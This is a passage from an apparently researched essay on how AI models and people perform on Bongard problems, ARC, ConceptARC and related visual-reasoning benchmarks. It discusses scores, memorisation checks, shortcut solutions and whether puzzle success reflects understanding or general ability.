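If the method claim is right, some of these techniques should have proved useful outside the puzzles, but researchers more often brought outside techniques into the puzzle programs. Foundalis took Phaeaco's small, partly random pieces of code from Copycat, the letter-string program. Depeweg and colleagues took their formula for preferring short rules from an existing model of how people learn concepts. Sonwane and colleagues combined two existing general tools. Raghuraman and colleagues say that the adjustment they recommend was already known to researchers who train systems on a few examples, though the leading methods had often left it out.

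Bongard problems have also been used in other research. Depeweg and colleagues say they are a standard demonstration in inductive logic programming, the branch of AI in which programs learn logical rules from examples. In psychology, *Perception and Simulation During Concept Learning* (Weitnauer, Goldstone and Ritter, 2023) uses them to study how people construct new descriptions as they learn a new concept. Both examples use the puzzles but not the methods that researchers invented to solve them.

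Today's vision-language models have no hand-made list of shapes or grammar of rules, but they can represent one picture differently depending on the others, as Bongard problems require. Most of these models are built on transformers, neural networks in which each part of the input can affect how the network represents the other parts. Linhares argued in 2000 that any solver would need something of this sort. But the engineers who designed transformers were working on translation, and Bongard problems played no part in the design. People who studied the puzzles were right about something a general system would need, but they did not supply the method.

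The lack of practical results is not strong evidence against the method claim, because the effort was small. Phaeaco was one student's doctoral project, and only a handful of groups have written solvers for the original problems since 1967. ARC has attracted far more programmers, so what happened to their methods is a better test.

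## How general-purpose AI models do on Bongard's original hundred problems

A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. To test one on a Bongard problem, researchers show it the twelve drawings and ask what separates the two sides, much as they would ask a person. Two studies have tested such models on the original hundred problems. The models are old by the standards of late 2026, but the studies are still the best evidence on how systems not built for these puzzles handle them.

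### Eight models, with and without a list of answers

A team based mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt ran the larger study, *Bongard in Wonderland*, and presented it at a machine-learning conference in 2025. The team tested five commercial models and three with freely downloadable weights. Each model received a high-resolution image of all twelve drawings, an explanation of the layout, and instructions to work through the drawings step by step and give one rule for each side. Every model tried every problem three times. GPT-4o, one of the eight models tested, judged whether the answers were right.

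OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 43 problems on average, and the weakest model solved seven. Models also failed some very simple puzzles. In BP#8, the shape is on the right side of the box in the left-hand pictures and on the left side in the right-hand pictures. No model solved it in any attempt. Their answers were rules about distorted shapes, symmetry or curved lines.

The team then asked the same models to choose the right pair of rules from a list. One version of the list had the solutions to all hundred problems, and the other had ten solutions, including the right one.

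| Model | Stated the rule unaided | Chose from 100 | Chose from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 43 | 57 | 91 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 37 | 80 |
| GPT-4o | 25 | 23 | 68 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 16 | 21 | 60 |
| Qwen2VL | 14 | 11 | 66 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 8 | 16 | 59 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 7 | 6 | 37 |

The longer list, which contained every answer, helped o1, but GPT-4o did slightly worse with it than without it. GPT-4o's difficulty was therefore probably not just in putting the rule into words. The short list helped every model a great deal, but a solver can often reject nine wrong rules without understanding the right one, for example because a rule mentions triangles and the pictures have none. The Darmstadt team raises this possibility and does not treat the high scores as proof of understanding.

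Using GPT-4o as the judge is a weakness, because a model that misses a concept might also misjudge an answer about it. The second study, by Langenfeld and colleagues, gives a rough check. They also tested GPT-4o, but two people judged its answers and counted 24 solved problems out of 99, compared with the automatic judge's 25 out of 100.

### Twenty people on the same puzzles

For comparison, the Darmstadt team recruited 30 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The only requirement was English as a first language. BP#1 was the example in the instructions, and participants saw the other 99 problems in Bongard's order, over three sessions of 33 problems that each took about half an hour. For each problem, they typed a rule for each side or clicked "I don't know", and they could earn a bonus for correct answers. They had to try more than half of a session's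 problems to continue to the next. Of the 23 people who finished, the team excluded two for trying too few problems and one for giving nonsensical answers, which left 20.

The best of the 20 participants solved 68 problems. Langenfeld and colleagues, who used the same data, put the average at about 47 and the average of the top five at about 63. Nearly twenty years earlier, under different conditions, Foundalis's 31 students averaged about 48 in an hour. The high forties therefore seems a fair estimate for an ordinary adult, though the online group's average may be slightly high because people who gave up easily could not stay in the study.

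The people and the models were good at different puzzles. The team sorted the problems into five categories by their rules. On problems about spatial relations, every model solved fewer than 25%, while the best participants solved more than 60%. On problems about named concepts, such as convex and concave, o1 solved about 77% and people averaged 54%. The team attributes this to the models' training on a great deal of text about geometry and to some people not knowing the terms.

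According to *Bongard in Wonderland*, o1 solved 16 problems that at least half of the participants missed, and most participants solved 31 that o1 missed. A solver who got exactly the problems that most participants got would have solved about 59. Nearly every problem was solved by at least one person, but all the models together, over all their attempts, solved only 66. o1 and people solved quite different puzzles, even though their totals, 43 for o1 and 47 for a person, are close.

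### Finding a rule and applying it

The Darmstadt team suspected that the models might not be seeing the drawings properly, so they gave each model the two correct concepts, such as clockwise and counter-clockwise, and asked which one applied to each of the twelve pictures. A model passed a problem only if it got all twelve right. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best, passing only 30 problems. The models that were strongest at finding rules did relatively badly.

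Some of the mistakes had a pattern. BP#16 depends on which way a spiral turns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o called almost every spiral clockwise. BP#55 depends on where a small circle is relative to a hollow in a larger shape. The models mostly answered according to whether the circle was on the left or right of the whole picture, which is a simpler question than the one in the prompt.

In the last task, each model listed possible rules without having to commit to one, and passed if the right pair was on its list. This was much easier. OpenAI's o1 listed the right rules for 72 problems, compared with 44 it had solved on its own, and LLaVA-OneVision listed them for 32, compared with five. When comparing tasks, the team counted a problem as solved if a model got it in at least two of three attempts, which is why o1's total is 44 here instead of its average of 43.

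Of those 44 problems, o1 passed all three main tasks on only 14. On the other 30, it stated the right rule unaided but failed to sort the pictures by that rule, to include it in a list of guesses, or both. In many such cases, the stronger models found the rule in both other tasks but still put at least one picture on the wrong side.

People who work out that the spirals on one side turn clockwise can normally check each spiral. The Darmstadt team therefore suggests that the models may guess a likely rule from the whole set of drawings without testing it on each one. Remembering a published solution could produce the same result. So could errors in perception, since a model might see enough in six pictures to guess what they have in common and still misread one or two of them.

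The sorting test is also very strict, because a model must sort all twelve pictures correctly to pass. If it sorts each picture correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it passes with probability $0.95^{12}$, or about 54%. At 90% per picture, this falls to 28%. A model could therefore apply its rules fairly well and still fail the test on most problems. o1 also had only one attempt at the sorting task, while the other models had three. The figure of 14 shows that o1 did not apply its rules reliably, but it is not evidence that o1 gave the other 30 answers without understanding them.

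For many problems, o1 could think of the right rule but did not pick it. If a separate checker had tested each of its guesses against the pictures and always kept the right one, o1 would have solved at least 72 problems instead of 44.

### Checking rules with programs

In February 2026, Langenfeld and colleagues published a system along these lines. A language model proposes rules in words, then writes small programs to test them against the drawings. The main version used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for both steps. BP#11, which has elongated shapes on the left and compact shapes on the right, shows why a program might help. No model in the Darmstadt study solved it.

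1. Claude looks at all twelve drawings and proposes rules, with the solutions to three other problems as examples of what a rule looks like. It proposes six with the solutions of the three preceding problems (BP#8 to BP#10 in this case) and six more with those of three problems chosen at random.
2. To test a rule, the system sets aside one picture from each side. Claude sees the other ten and writes programs that take a picture and return "yes" or "no". It also gets a sample program for a similar rule, from a stock that covers 59 of the Bongard problems.
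3. Claude can leave a number in a program open and give only a range for it. For BP#11 the program might measure how close a shape is to a circle and call it elongated if the result falls below some threshold. Software then tries 15 values for the threshold, using the results so far to choose the next one, and keeps the value that sorts the most pictures correctly.
4. If a program still makes mistakes on the ten pictures, Claude revises it once and the software fits it again.
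5. The best programs vote on the two pictures that the system set aside, as long as they sorted at least nine of the ten correctly. If no program did, Claude looks at the ten labelled pictures and classifies the other two by reasoning in words.

A common measure of how close a shape is to a circle is

$$c = \frac{4\pi A}{P^2}$$

where $A$ is the area and $P$ the perimeter. A circle scores 1, a square about 0.79, and a strip ten times as long as it is wide about 0.26. Claude probably knows the formula from its training, but the formula does not say where "elongated" ends and "compact" begins in Bongard's drawings. Suppose that the elongated shapes in a problem score up to 0.4 and the compact ones at least 0.6. Any threshold between those values works. Fifteen random guesses between 0 and 1 would hit that gap at least once about 96% of the time, so the search is easy once the program measures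 the right thing. Langenfeld and colleagues thought it impractical to expect a language model to guess such a number while writing the program.

Setting two pictures aside guards against accidental rules like the decision tree's for BP#71, because a program that fits the other ten by accident has a fair chance of getting those two wrong.

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the whole system solved 51 of the 99 problems that people had also tried. Claude alone solved 44, just below the human average of 47. GPT-4o solved 24 alone and 31 with the system, so both models solved seven more problems with it.

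Langenfeld and colleagues gave the system the right rule and tested only whether it could apply the rule to set-aside pictures. On spatial problems, Claude classified 74% of the pictures correctly by reasoning in words and 79% with programs. On problems about number, it got 88% with words and only 76% with programs, perhaps because a program must specify what to count, and the parts that matter differ from one picture to the next. Combining words and programs beat words alone in three of the five categories, but was slightly worse on number and size. Over all the problems, Claude got 83.5% with words alone, even with the correct rule and ten labelled examples, and 86.5% with the combination.

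Better checking could not help when the right rule was never among the guesses. In BP#75, a triangle lies on the concave side of an arc. Models did about as well as people, or better, on earlier problems about concavity and about triangles, but Claude never proposed the combination. Langenfeld and colleagues see this as a weakness in combining familiar concepts. The system also failed on BP#46, where people easily see a triangle lying on top of a circle. Both people and the system did badly on BP#90, where the drawings make the simple idea of three against five hard to see.

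The total of 51 came from a system that, as a whole, was not a general-purpose model. The researchers wrote its software for Bongard problems and supplied programs for 59 of them. They do not mention removing a problem's own program from the stock before testing the system on that problem. The system also saw the solutions to the preceding problems, and in Bongard's order those can serve as hints. The fairest figure for a general-purpose model in this study is 44, slightly below the average person's score.

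### Whether the models had seen the answers

The answers to Bongard's hundred problems are online. Foundalis's *Index of Bongard Problems* has the drawings and a link to the solutions, and the On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems gives the rule at the top of each entry. Companies train their models on huge collections of web pages, which may well include both sites. The Darmstadt team chose the high-resolution drawings partly because they are less widely distributed, but admits that the problems could still have been in the training data.

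Langenfeld and colleagues tested for memorised answers by swapping the two sides. In their checking task, the left-hand pictures normally fit the rule and the right-hand pictures don't. In the swapped version, the model got the right-hand rule, so the right-hand pictures fit instead. A model that had memorised which drawings go with "yes" might have done worse. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 83.5% to 83.8% for Claude and from 77.5% to 77.1% for GPT-4o. Langenfeld and colleagues conclude that memorisation does not fully explain the results.

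This is reasonable for the checking task, but it has very little bearing on the 44 problems that Claude solved. In the checking task, the model already has the rule, so it gains nothing from remembering it. In the solving task, Claude might recognise the drawings of BP#19, for example, and recall that the answer is a horizontal neck versus a vertical one. Swapping the sides would not expose this, because the model could state the two halves of the answer in the opposite order.

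The failures are better evidence of whether the models had memorised the published solutions. A model that had done so should have solved BP#8, whose answer is just "right" and "left", and should have easily chosen the right answers from a list of all the solutions. OpenAI's o1 chose wrongly for 43 problems. The models were also far better at named concepts than at spatial relations, which memory would not obviously explain, since the solutions to both are on the same web pages. It seems unlikely that the models were mostly reciting, but they may have recalled some answers, and nobody can tell from these studies how many. Researchers could find out by testing models on new drawings that follow the same rules, or on problems created after the models were trained.

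### Newer models, and a puzzle made to be unfamiliar

The newest published score on the original hundred appears to be the 51 that Langenfeld and colleagues reported for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. Nobody seems to have published a score for a model released in late 2025 or 2026. Xu, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *RuleForge*, tested a recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but on newly generated puzzles in Bongard's style. Models have improved so much since early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is no guide to what current ones can do. For example, ARC Prize's *Results* page for November 2026 lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 93.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Someone could run a current model on the whole set in an afternoon, but the risk that the answers were in its training data has grown with every year they have been online.

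Hodges, who wrote about Hofstadter's imagined program, drew a new problem by hand in August 2026 to get around this. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Bongard Problems' *BP1293* describes it as a test for AI models that could not have seen it in training. Each picture has dots and one straight line. In the left-hand pictures, the line divides the dots into two groups whose sizes are neighbours in the Fibonacci sequence (0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number is the sum of the two before it). One picture has five dots on one side and eight on the other. In the right-hand pictures, the group sizes are not neighbours in the sequence.

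Hodges chose the right-hand pictures to rule out easier answers. One divides the dots into two and five, which are both Fibonacci numbers but not neighbours in the sequence, so it excludes the rule that both groups are Fibonacci numbers. Another has three dots on one side and none on the other. The total is a Fibonacci number but the division is wrong, which excludes a rule about totals.

The Encyclopedia's entry gives no scores for any model. A model that found the rule in August could not have memorised it, whereas one that solves BP#19 might have. But finding the August rule required only counting up to eight, noticing which side of a line each dot is on, and recognising the Fibonacci sequence. That sequence appears often in language models' training data, so the puzzle suits them better than BP#75 does, while people who have forgotten their school mathematics may not solve it. Success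 would be good evidence that a model can find an unfamiliar rule, but not that it can see an odd blob as a shape with a neck.

The puzzle also did not stay unfamiliar for long. Hodges's *Revision history for BP1293* (2026) shows that the Encyclopedia published it with the answer on 20 August 2026. A model trained on later web pages may have seen it, and one that can search the web could look it up. To continue this kind of testing, someone would have to draw many such puzzles and keep them private until the test, as ARC's organisers do.

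### What near-average scores mean for the three claims

Matching the average person on Bongard's problems does not show that a machine is generally intelligent. The average participant missed 52 of the 99 problems, and the Langenfeld system, which uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did better. Yet a year later, models more capable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3's games, which ordinary people learn to play without instructions. This does not refute the original claim that a machine able to solve the puzzles in general would be generally intelligent, because the Langenfeld system failed on nearly half of them.

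The scores better support the claim of progress. GPT-4o solved 25 problems, and o1, a later OpenAI model that was generally better at reasoning, solved 43. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 31 in one study, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 44 in the other. These models were improving at many other tasks, and there is no sign that their makers trained them specifically on Bongard problems, so the higher scores probably reflect broader improvement rather than practice on these puzzles. However, the comparison covers only a few models, and the two Claude scores come from studies that used different judges and prompts.

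Totals are much less informative when they compare different kinds of system. RF4, for example, nearly matched o1's total, but it worked from hand-written descriptions. Rising scores can indicate rising general ability only among systems that start from the drawings and were not designed around the puzzles. The score of 51 does not meet that condition, because part of the gain over 44 came from software that the researchers wrote to solve the puzzles.

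The results seem to count most against the method claim. The best general-purpose models, which did not come out of work on Bongard problems, solved about three times as many of the hundred as Phaeaco did from the same sort of raw drawings. Foundalis had expected the opposite order, with a program that could solve the puzzles leading to one that could see and think more generally.

Langenfeld and colleagues' system is a partial exception, because it tests formal rules against the pictures, as Depeweg and colleagues' program did. Langenfeld and colleagues say they got the idea of combining programs and words from research on ARC, which had found that each solves problems the other cannot. That technique did carry over, but only from one kind of visual puzzle to another.

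## Whether a right answer shows that the system has grasped the concept

Comparisons like the one between o1, Claude and ordinary adults count solved problems, which treats each right answer as a sign that the solver found the rule. People who believe that rising scores show rising general ability rely on this assumption, because a concept that the solver has not grasped cannot help it anywhere else. Sceptics reply that a solver can answer correctly without finding the rule. Researchers have therefore tested the same concept with different material, or asked for the rule as well as the answer. Even a correctly stated rule leaves some doubt, since o1 often stated the right rule for a Bongard problem and then put some of the pictures on the wrong side.

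### Answering without seeing the question

RAVEN is a 2019 dataset of software-generated puzzles in the style of Raven's matrices, each with eight options for the missing cell. Neural networks came to score higher on it than people. But the network that Mitchell cites as a warning did well after training on the answer options alone, because the way the software generated the wrong options created a shortcut.

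1. It started from the right answer, say a large grey triangle.
2. It made each of the seven wrong options by changing one property of the right answer. In this example, three have a different shape, two have a different size and two have a different shade.
3. Five of the eight options are therefore triangles, six are large and six are grey.
4. Only one option has the commonest shape, the commonest size and the commonest shade, and it is the right answer.

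A network that chooses answers by counting how often each property appears among the options doesn't need to understand rows, columns or rules, yet its score looks the same as one earned by reasoning. Researchers later repaired the dataset by balancing the options. If the eight options are all the combinations of two shapes, two sizes and two shades, each property appears in exactly four of them, so counting doesn't reveal the answer.

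Balanced options remove only this shortcut. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) mentions earlier work in which Mitchell's group took programs that had beaten people on RAVEN and gave them new variations on the same concepts. The programs had not learned the concepts in a form that carried over to the variations.

### Sixteen concepts in many settings

ConceptARC applies the same idea to ARC's coloured grids. It has ten hand-made tasks for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "above and below", and three test grids for each task. For the concept of sameness, one task is to keep only the objects that share a shape, and another is to keep only the lines that share a direction. A third is to compare two halves of a grid and copy both if they match. A program with a good routine for comparing shapes could solve one of these and fail the other two.

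Moskvichev and colleagues gave the tasks to 415 people, with three attempts at each test grid. Averaged over the concepts, people solved about 91%. The program that had won the 2020 ARC competition solved about 51%, and GPT-4 solved about 19%. GPT-4's score is now only of historical interest, but the winning program's results still show how the method can reveal differences that a single overall score would hide. The program, which searched for combinations of 142 grid operations that its author had written, solved 77% of the test grids about extending something to a boundary and 23% of those about copying, while people solved more than 90% of both.

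ConceptARC has only three test grids per task, and its tasks have been public since 2023. In November 2026, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues used software to produce 1,600 new tasks on the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids for each, in *ConceptARC at Scale*. Moskvichev and colleagues had doubted that software could produce interesting variations on a concept without understanding it. The new generator gets around this partly by combining parts that people supply, namely a layout, a way of selecting objects and an action. The team also checked every task by hand.

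The best model in the study, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63% of the test grids. It solved at least one of the ten grids in 93% of tasks, but all ten in only 23%. If the model either knew a rule perfectly or not at all, it would have solved all ten in about 63% of tasks. If it had an independent 63% chance of solving each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The observed 23% is between these figures, so the model seems to have grasped some rules firmly and others only in part, or to have applied them carelessly. Most ARC tasks have only one test grid, which is too few to distinguish these possibilities.

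Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights, which are weaker than the best commercial ones, and they did not test people. Someone copying a large grid also makes occasional mistakes, and nobody knows how often an ordinary adult would get all ten right.

Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the models' internal numbers after they had read a task's examples, and measured how often these numbers were closer for two tasks of the same kind than for two tasks of different kinds. Chance would give 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, tasks that shared an action, such as recolouring or removing objects, were closer up to 73% of the time. Tasks that shared a concept, such as inside and outside, were closer about 64% of the time at the same point in the network. The model therefore seems to represent something more general than single tasks, though it groups them more by action than by concept.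 This is only a correlation, and the researchers have not shown that the model uses these groupings to find its answers.

### Right grids from the wrong rules

In a 2025 study of ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues classified rules as intended, unintended but fitting the examples, or wrong. When o3, then OpenAI's leading reasoning model, received the grids as text, it got 76% of them right. About 27% of those right answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison slightly favors people, because the team could not classify 19% of the rules people gave, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. People also wrote down rules only for the grids they solved.

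One ConceptARC task shows a row of colours, and the answer is the one in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by listing the colours that appeared least often, sorting them by their code numbers and taking the second smallest. In another task, coloured shapes overlap like sheets of paper and the solver has to find the bottom one. Claude chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it, which works when the shapes on top hide much of the bottom one. This rule fits the examples and the task's other test grids, but it would fail on a stack whose top shape had holes in it.

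A model can also find the intended rule but apply it badly, as Claude did in about 30% of its wrong answers. The models' rules varied between runs. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 test grids three times, each model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55% of cases, so a single run is a poor guide to which rules a model can find.

Some of the unintended rules used the code numbers that stand for colours, as when Gemini used them to break ties. The numbers are supposed to be arbitrary, so Beger and colleagues replaced them with symbols such as "!" and "?" and tested GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, on the public ARC tasks. Its score fell from about 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from about 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. They conclude that the model had become too dependent on the numerical format, probably from training on ARC tasks. That seems likely, although punctuation marks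 may also be harder for a language model to process than digits.

If ARC measures the kind of generalisation people manage, as its organisers say it does, about a quarter of o3's successes do not count. A defender of the scores can argue that any rule that fits all the examples is a legitimate solution, whatever the designer intended. Beger and colleagues partly agree, and they accept that inhuman ways of reasoning can be valuable in science.

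These figures come from models that companies have since replaced. Nobody seems to have published the same check on the rules of a current leading model, and such models score close to the maximum on ARC-AGI-1.

### One rule put to five uses

Someone who understands a rule can usually do more with it than produce the next answer. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. In one of these tasks, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and the position of that cell decides the colour of the whole row in the output. A model that has understood this should be able to:

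- write a program that carries out the rule on any such grid
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair of its own
- repair a pair that breaks the rule
- work backwards from a coloured output to an input that would produce it.

The five models were strong ones from earlier in 2026, run mostly at low reasoning effort. They produced the right output grid in 63% to 89% of tasks, but passed all five other tests in only 21% to 58%. On 50 new tasks the team made by hand, no model passed all five of those tests in more than 8%.

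Part of this drop comes simply from requiring five passes. A model that passed each test 90% of the time, independently, would pass all five only 59% of the time. The team therefore took 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had passed everything and compared two ways of asking five questions. Asking one question of each kind exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and asking five questions of a single kind did so in 20.2%. Varying the questions does find extra failures, but repeating one kind would have found most of them. The test therefore exposes mostly unreliability, and to a smaller extent an inability to use a rule in a new way. There is also no human score on all five tests for comparison.

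The result matters more for the claim that scores track general ability. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the right grid about equally often, yet Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of tasks and Claude on 38%. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on the ordinary test, nine points below MiniMax M2.5, but passed all five tests on 39% of tasks, compared with MiniMax's 21%. Beger and colleagues show that the proportion by which shortcuts and slips inflate a score differs a good deal from model to model, so ordinary scores can rank models wrongly.

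### Bongard's concepts in photographs

Bongard-OpenWorld uses photographs for its Bongard problems and draws its concepts from everyday scenes, such as the top of a snow-covered mountain. In *Reasoning Limitations of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Małkiński, Pawlonka and Mańdziuk (2025) tested vision-language models from 2024 on 100 of these problems. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 96% accuracy when they had to put two new pictures on the right sides. When they were shown the whole problem and asked to state the rule, Gemini stated it correctly for 13 problems and Claude for 10. These figures rose to 32 and 53 when the models first described each picture separately and then worked from the descriptions.

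General appearance may be enough to reach the 96%, since a new photograph of a snowy summit looks like the other snowy summits. Bongard's concepts are harder to sort that way, because a triangle above a circle looks much like a circle above a triangle. Małkiński and colleagues therefore built Bongard-RWR, 60 problems that use photographs to express concepts from his original hundred. They found some of the pictures through an image search that GPT-4o helped to run, and picked or photographed the rest by hand.

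Thirty people solved an average of 39 of the 60 puzzles, and the weakest solved 23. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 13, and all eight models together, over every way of prompting them, solved about as many as the weakest person. If the models had failed on Bongard's drawings only because such drawings are rare in their training data, photographs should have helped. They did not, and the team concludes that the models have trouble with the abstract concepts. But photographs also add colours, backgrounds and irrelevant objects, so they may have removed one difficulty and added another. The people's scores make this less likely to be the whole explanation.

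Sixty problems make a small test. In *Bongard-RWR+*, Pawlonka, Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) used image-generating software to make 5,400. Two people checked every picture and threw out about 30%. The concept "vertical" might appear as a tree, a building or a standing figure. The 5,400 problems cover only 49 concepts, so the larger number makes average scores steadier but does not make the test much broader.

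The strongest model tested, InternVL2.5, picked the right concept from 16 options 57% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. But when it had to place one new picture on the left or right, it scored 50%, no better than chance. A model that picked the concept because it understood it should have been able to apply it to a new picture. More probably, InternVL2.5 ruled out the options that plainly did not fit. These models are also well behind current ones.

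### Choosing a rule and explaining it

Bongard-Forge100k, which Xu and colleagues published in October 2026, is the newest dataset of this kind. It contains 108,797 software-generated problems built on 62 basic rules. For 3,500 of them, the software combined rules in 24 ways that never occur in the training problems. A combined rule might require that there be more outlined than filled objects and that the largest object contain the smallest. On the side that doesn't follow the rule, the software includes pictures that meet one condition but break the other, so neither condition alone is enough.

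On these combinations, GPT-6 Sol chose the right rule from a list 84% of the time, but explained the rule correctly in its own words only 5% of the time. The list seems to have had four options, since one untrained model scored 25%. To score 84% by either knowing the rule or guessing blindly, the model would have had to know the rule 79% of the time, and the 5% shows that it didn't. It could instead have eliminated wrong options, which may be especially easy with a combined rule because an option can fail on either of two conditions. That would explain why GPT-6 Sol chose correctly less often on the ordinary rules (69%) than on the combinations, yet explained correctly more often (21%).

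The 5% figure depends on a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, which marked each explanation by comparing it with the official rule. Xu and colleagues checked the model against human judgement on 400 explanations and found 94% agreement, but they do not report agreement separately for explanations that people accepted and ones they rejected. If people would accept only 5% of the explanations, a judge that rejected all of them would agree with people 95% of the time, so 94% agreement would be weak evidence that the model marks accurately.

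The judge and the people disagreed on about 24 of the 400 explanations, and half of the 400 came from the new combinations. At worst, all 24 were good explanations of combined rules that the judge wrongly rejected, which would be 12% of that half. If the judge was equally harsh on GPT-6 Sol, the model's true score would be about 17%, still far below 84%. The error could be larger if GPT-6 Sol worded its rules in ways that the small judge handled especially badly.

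The test was also zero-shot, so GPT-6 Sol got no training and no worked examples. Nothing indicated that a rule would have two parts, and an explanation that found only one counted as wrong. That marking is fair, because one part alone does not separate the pictures, but telling the model to look for two parts might have raised its score. Training on the benchmark helped UniLIP, one of the small models, explain 16% of the new combinations, three times as many as GPT-6 Sol.

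In another part of the study, GPT-6 Sol received a rule in words and wrote a program to draw pictures that followed or broke it. For the new combinations, 83% of the pictures followed or broke the rule as intended. So it could work with a combined rule when given one. It rarely worked out the rule from the twelve pictures, either because it misread them or because it did not think of the right combination.

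### Seeing and reasoning

ARC offers the cleanest way to separate these two explanations, because its grids can be translated into text without loss by replacing each coloured cell with a digit. Mitchell (2023), in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, found that on ConceptARC the version of GPT-4 that took pictures did substantially worse than the version that read text. Beger and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with reasoning models. These are the percentages of the 480 test grids that each model solved, and the percentages for which it stated the intended rule.

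| Solver | Right grid, from text | Right grid, from pictures | Right grid, from pictures, with Python | Intended rule, from pictures, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77 | 6 | 29 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60 | 5 | 7 | 14 |
| People | Not tested | 73 | Not tested | Not tested |

The puzzles are the same in both formats, so the models must do much worse on pictures than on text because they misread the pictures. They misjudged the size of the grid, put objects slightly out of place or matched colours to the wrong numbers. When o3 could write Python programs, it used image-processing software to recover some of what it had missed. Even then, about half of its answers contained errors of this kind, as did three quarters of Gemini's.

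Switching from text to pictures hurt o3's output grids much more than its rules. With Python available, its share of correct grids fell from 76% to 29%, while its share of intended rules, calculated from the team's breakdown, fell only from about 57% to 40%. With pictures, it often saw enough to find the intended rule but not enough to produce the right grid. Accuracy alone overstated the models' grasp of the concepts with text and understated it with pictures.

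A wrong grid doesn't always mean that the system failed to see or reason correctly. When given the grids as text, o3 did worst on tasks about cleaning up stray cells, solving 47% to people's 89%, but it beat people on counting tasks, 80% to 61%. A clean-up task requires reproducing a large grid almost in full, while the answer to a counting task is often one short row. The work of writing out the answer may explain part of the difference.

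People have only been given these tasks as pictures. Given pages of digits instead, they might do badly or use number tricks like the ones the models used. Comparing a machine reading text with a person looking at coloured shapes is therefore weak evidence of which reasons better.

Bongard problems have no such neutral translation, though researchers have tried captions. When Pawlonka and colleagues had InternVL2.5 sort pictures by their descriptions, its score rose from 50% to 57%, which suggests that handling many images at once was part of the trouble. Małkiński and colleagues saw a larger gain on their photographs, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from solving one problem to solving 13. But a caption may leave out the one feature that matters if it is written before anyone knows the rule, and writing it afterwards gives the answer away. RF4's hand-written descriptions had the same defect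 thirty years earlier.

Researchers can measure errors of plain perception by giving a model the rule. When Langenfeld and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the right rule, it still put about a sixth of new pictures on the wrong side. Such mistakes are weak evidence of whether a model can form concepts. Failing to see the blobs in BP#19 as shapes with necks is a different kind of error, because a solver that sees the necks only has to notice their direction. If Linhares is right that a solver has to work out what the objects are while it looks for the rule, a model that doesn't see the necks has failed at what the puzzle tests, and better eyesight alone would not have helped.

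## Whether high scores on abstract puzzles go with general ability

A machine could understand every puzzle it solves and still be good at nothing else. To learn whether rising puzzle scores reflect rising general ability, researchers have to compare them with the same systems' performance on other tasks. Bongard's hundred problems are of little use for this because only two studies have tested general-purpose models on them. ARC is more useful because its results go back to 2019 and most large AI companies have had models tested on it.

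### The scores and the conditions behind them

The scores come from two kinds of test. In the yearly contests, teams submit a program that attempts tasks almost nobody has seen, on modest hardware and without internet access. The ARC Prize Foundation also tests companies' models by sending them a separate "semi-private" set of tasks over the internet. It makes the companies agree not to keep these tasks, but admits that some may leak over time.

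For five years almost every system scored poorly. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations, and according to *ARC-AGI-3* this approach dominated for the next three years. Language models did worse. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), gives 0% for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. The best contest score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024 (ARC Prize, 2024). That December, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the foundation's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained it on ARC's public training tasks, which exist for that purpose, so unlike a human volunteer, o3 had already seen the format.

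Scores fell again on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that the best of that year's 15,154 contest entries scored 24%, at a computing cost of 20 cents a task. The leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, but this time their scores recovered within six months.

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, remembers and is allowed to do during a test. The foundation's "standard" harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. A "provider adapter" uses the model provider's own features for keeping the model's private reasoning and condensing a long history. A dash in the table means the sources give no figure.

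| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% | – | – |
| 2020 | Best contest entry | 20% | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | – | – |
| Late 2024 | Best contest entry | 55.5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3, early version | 75.7% | – | – |
| November 2025 | Best contest entry | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
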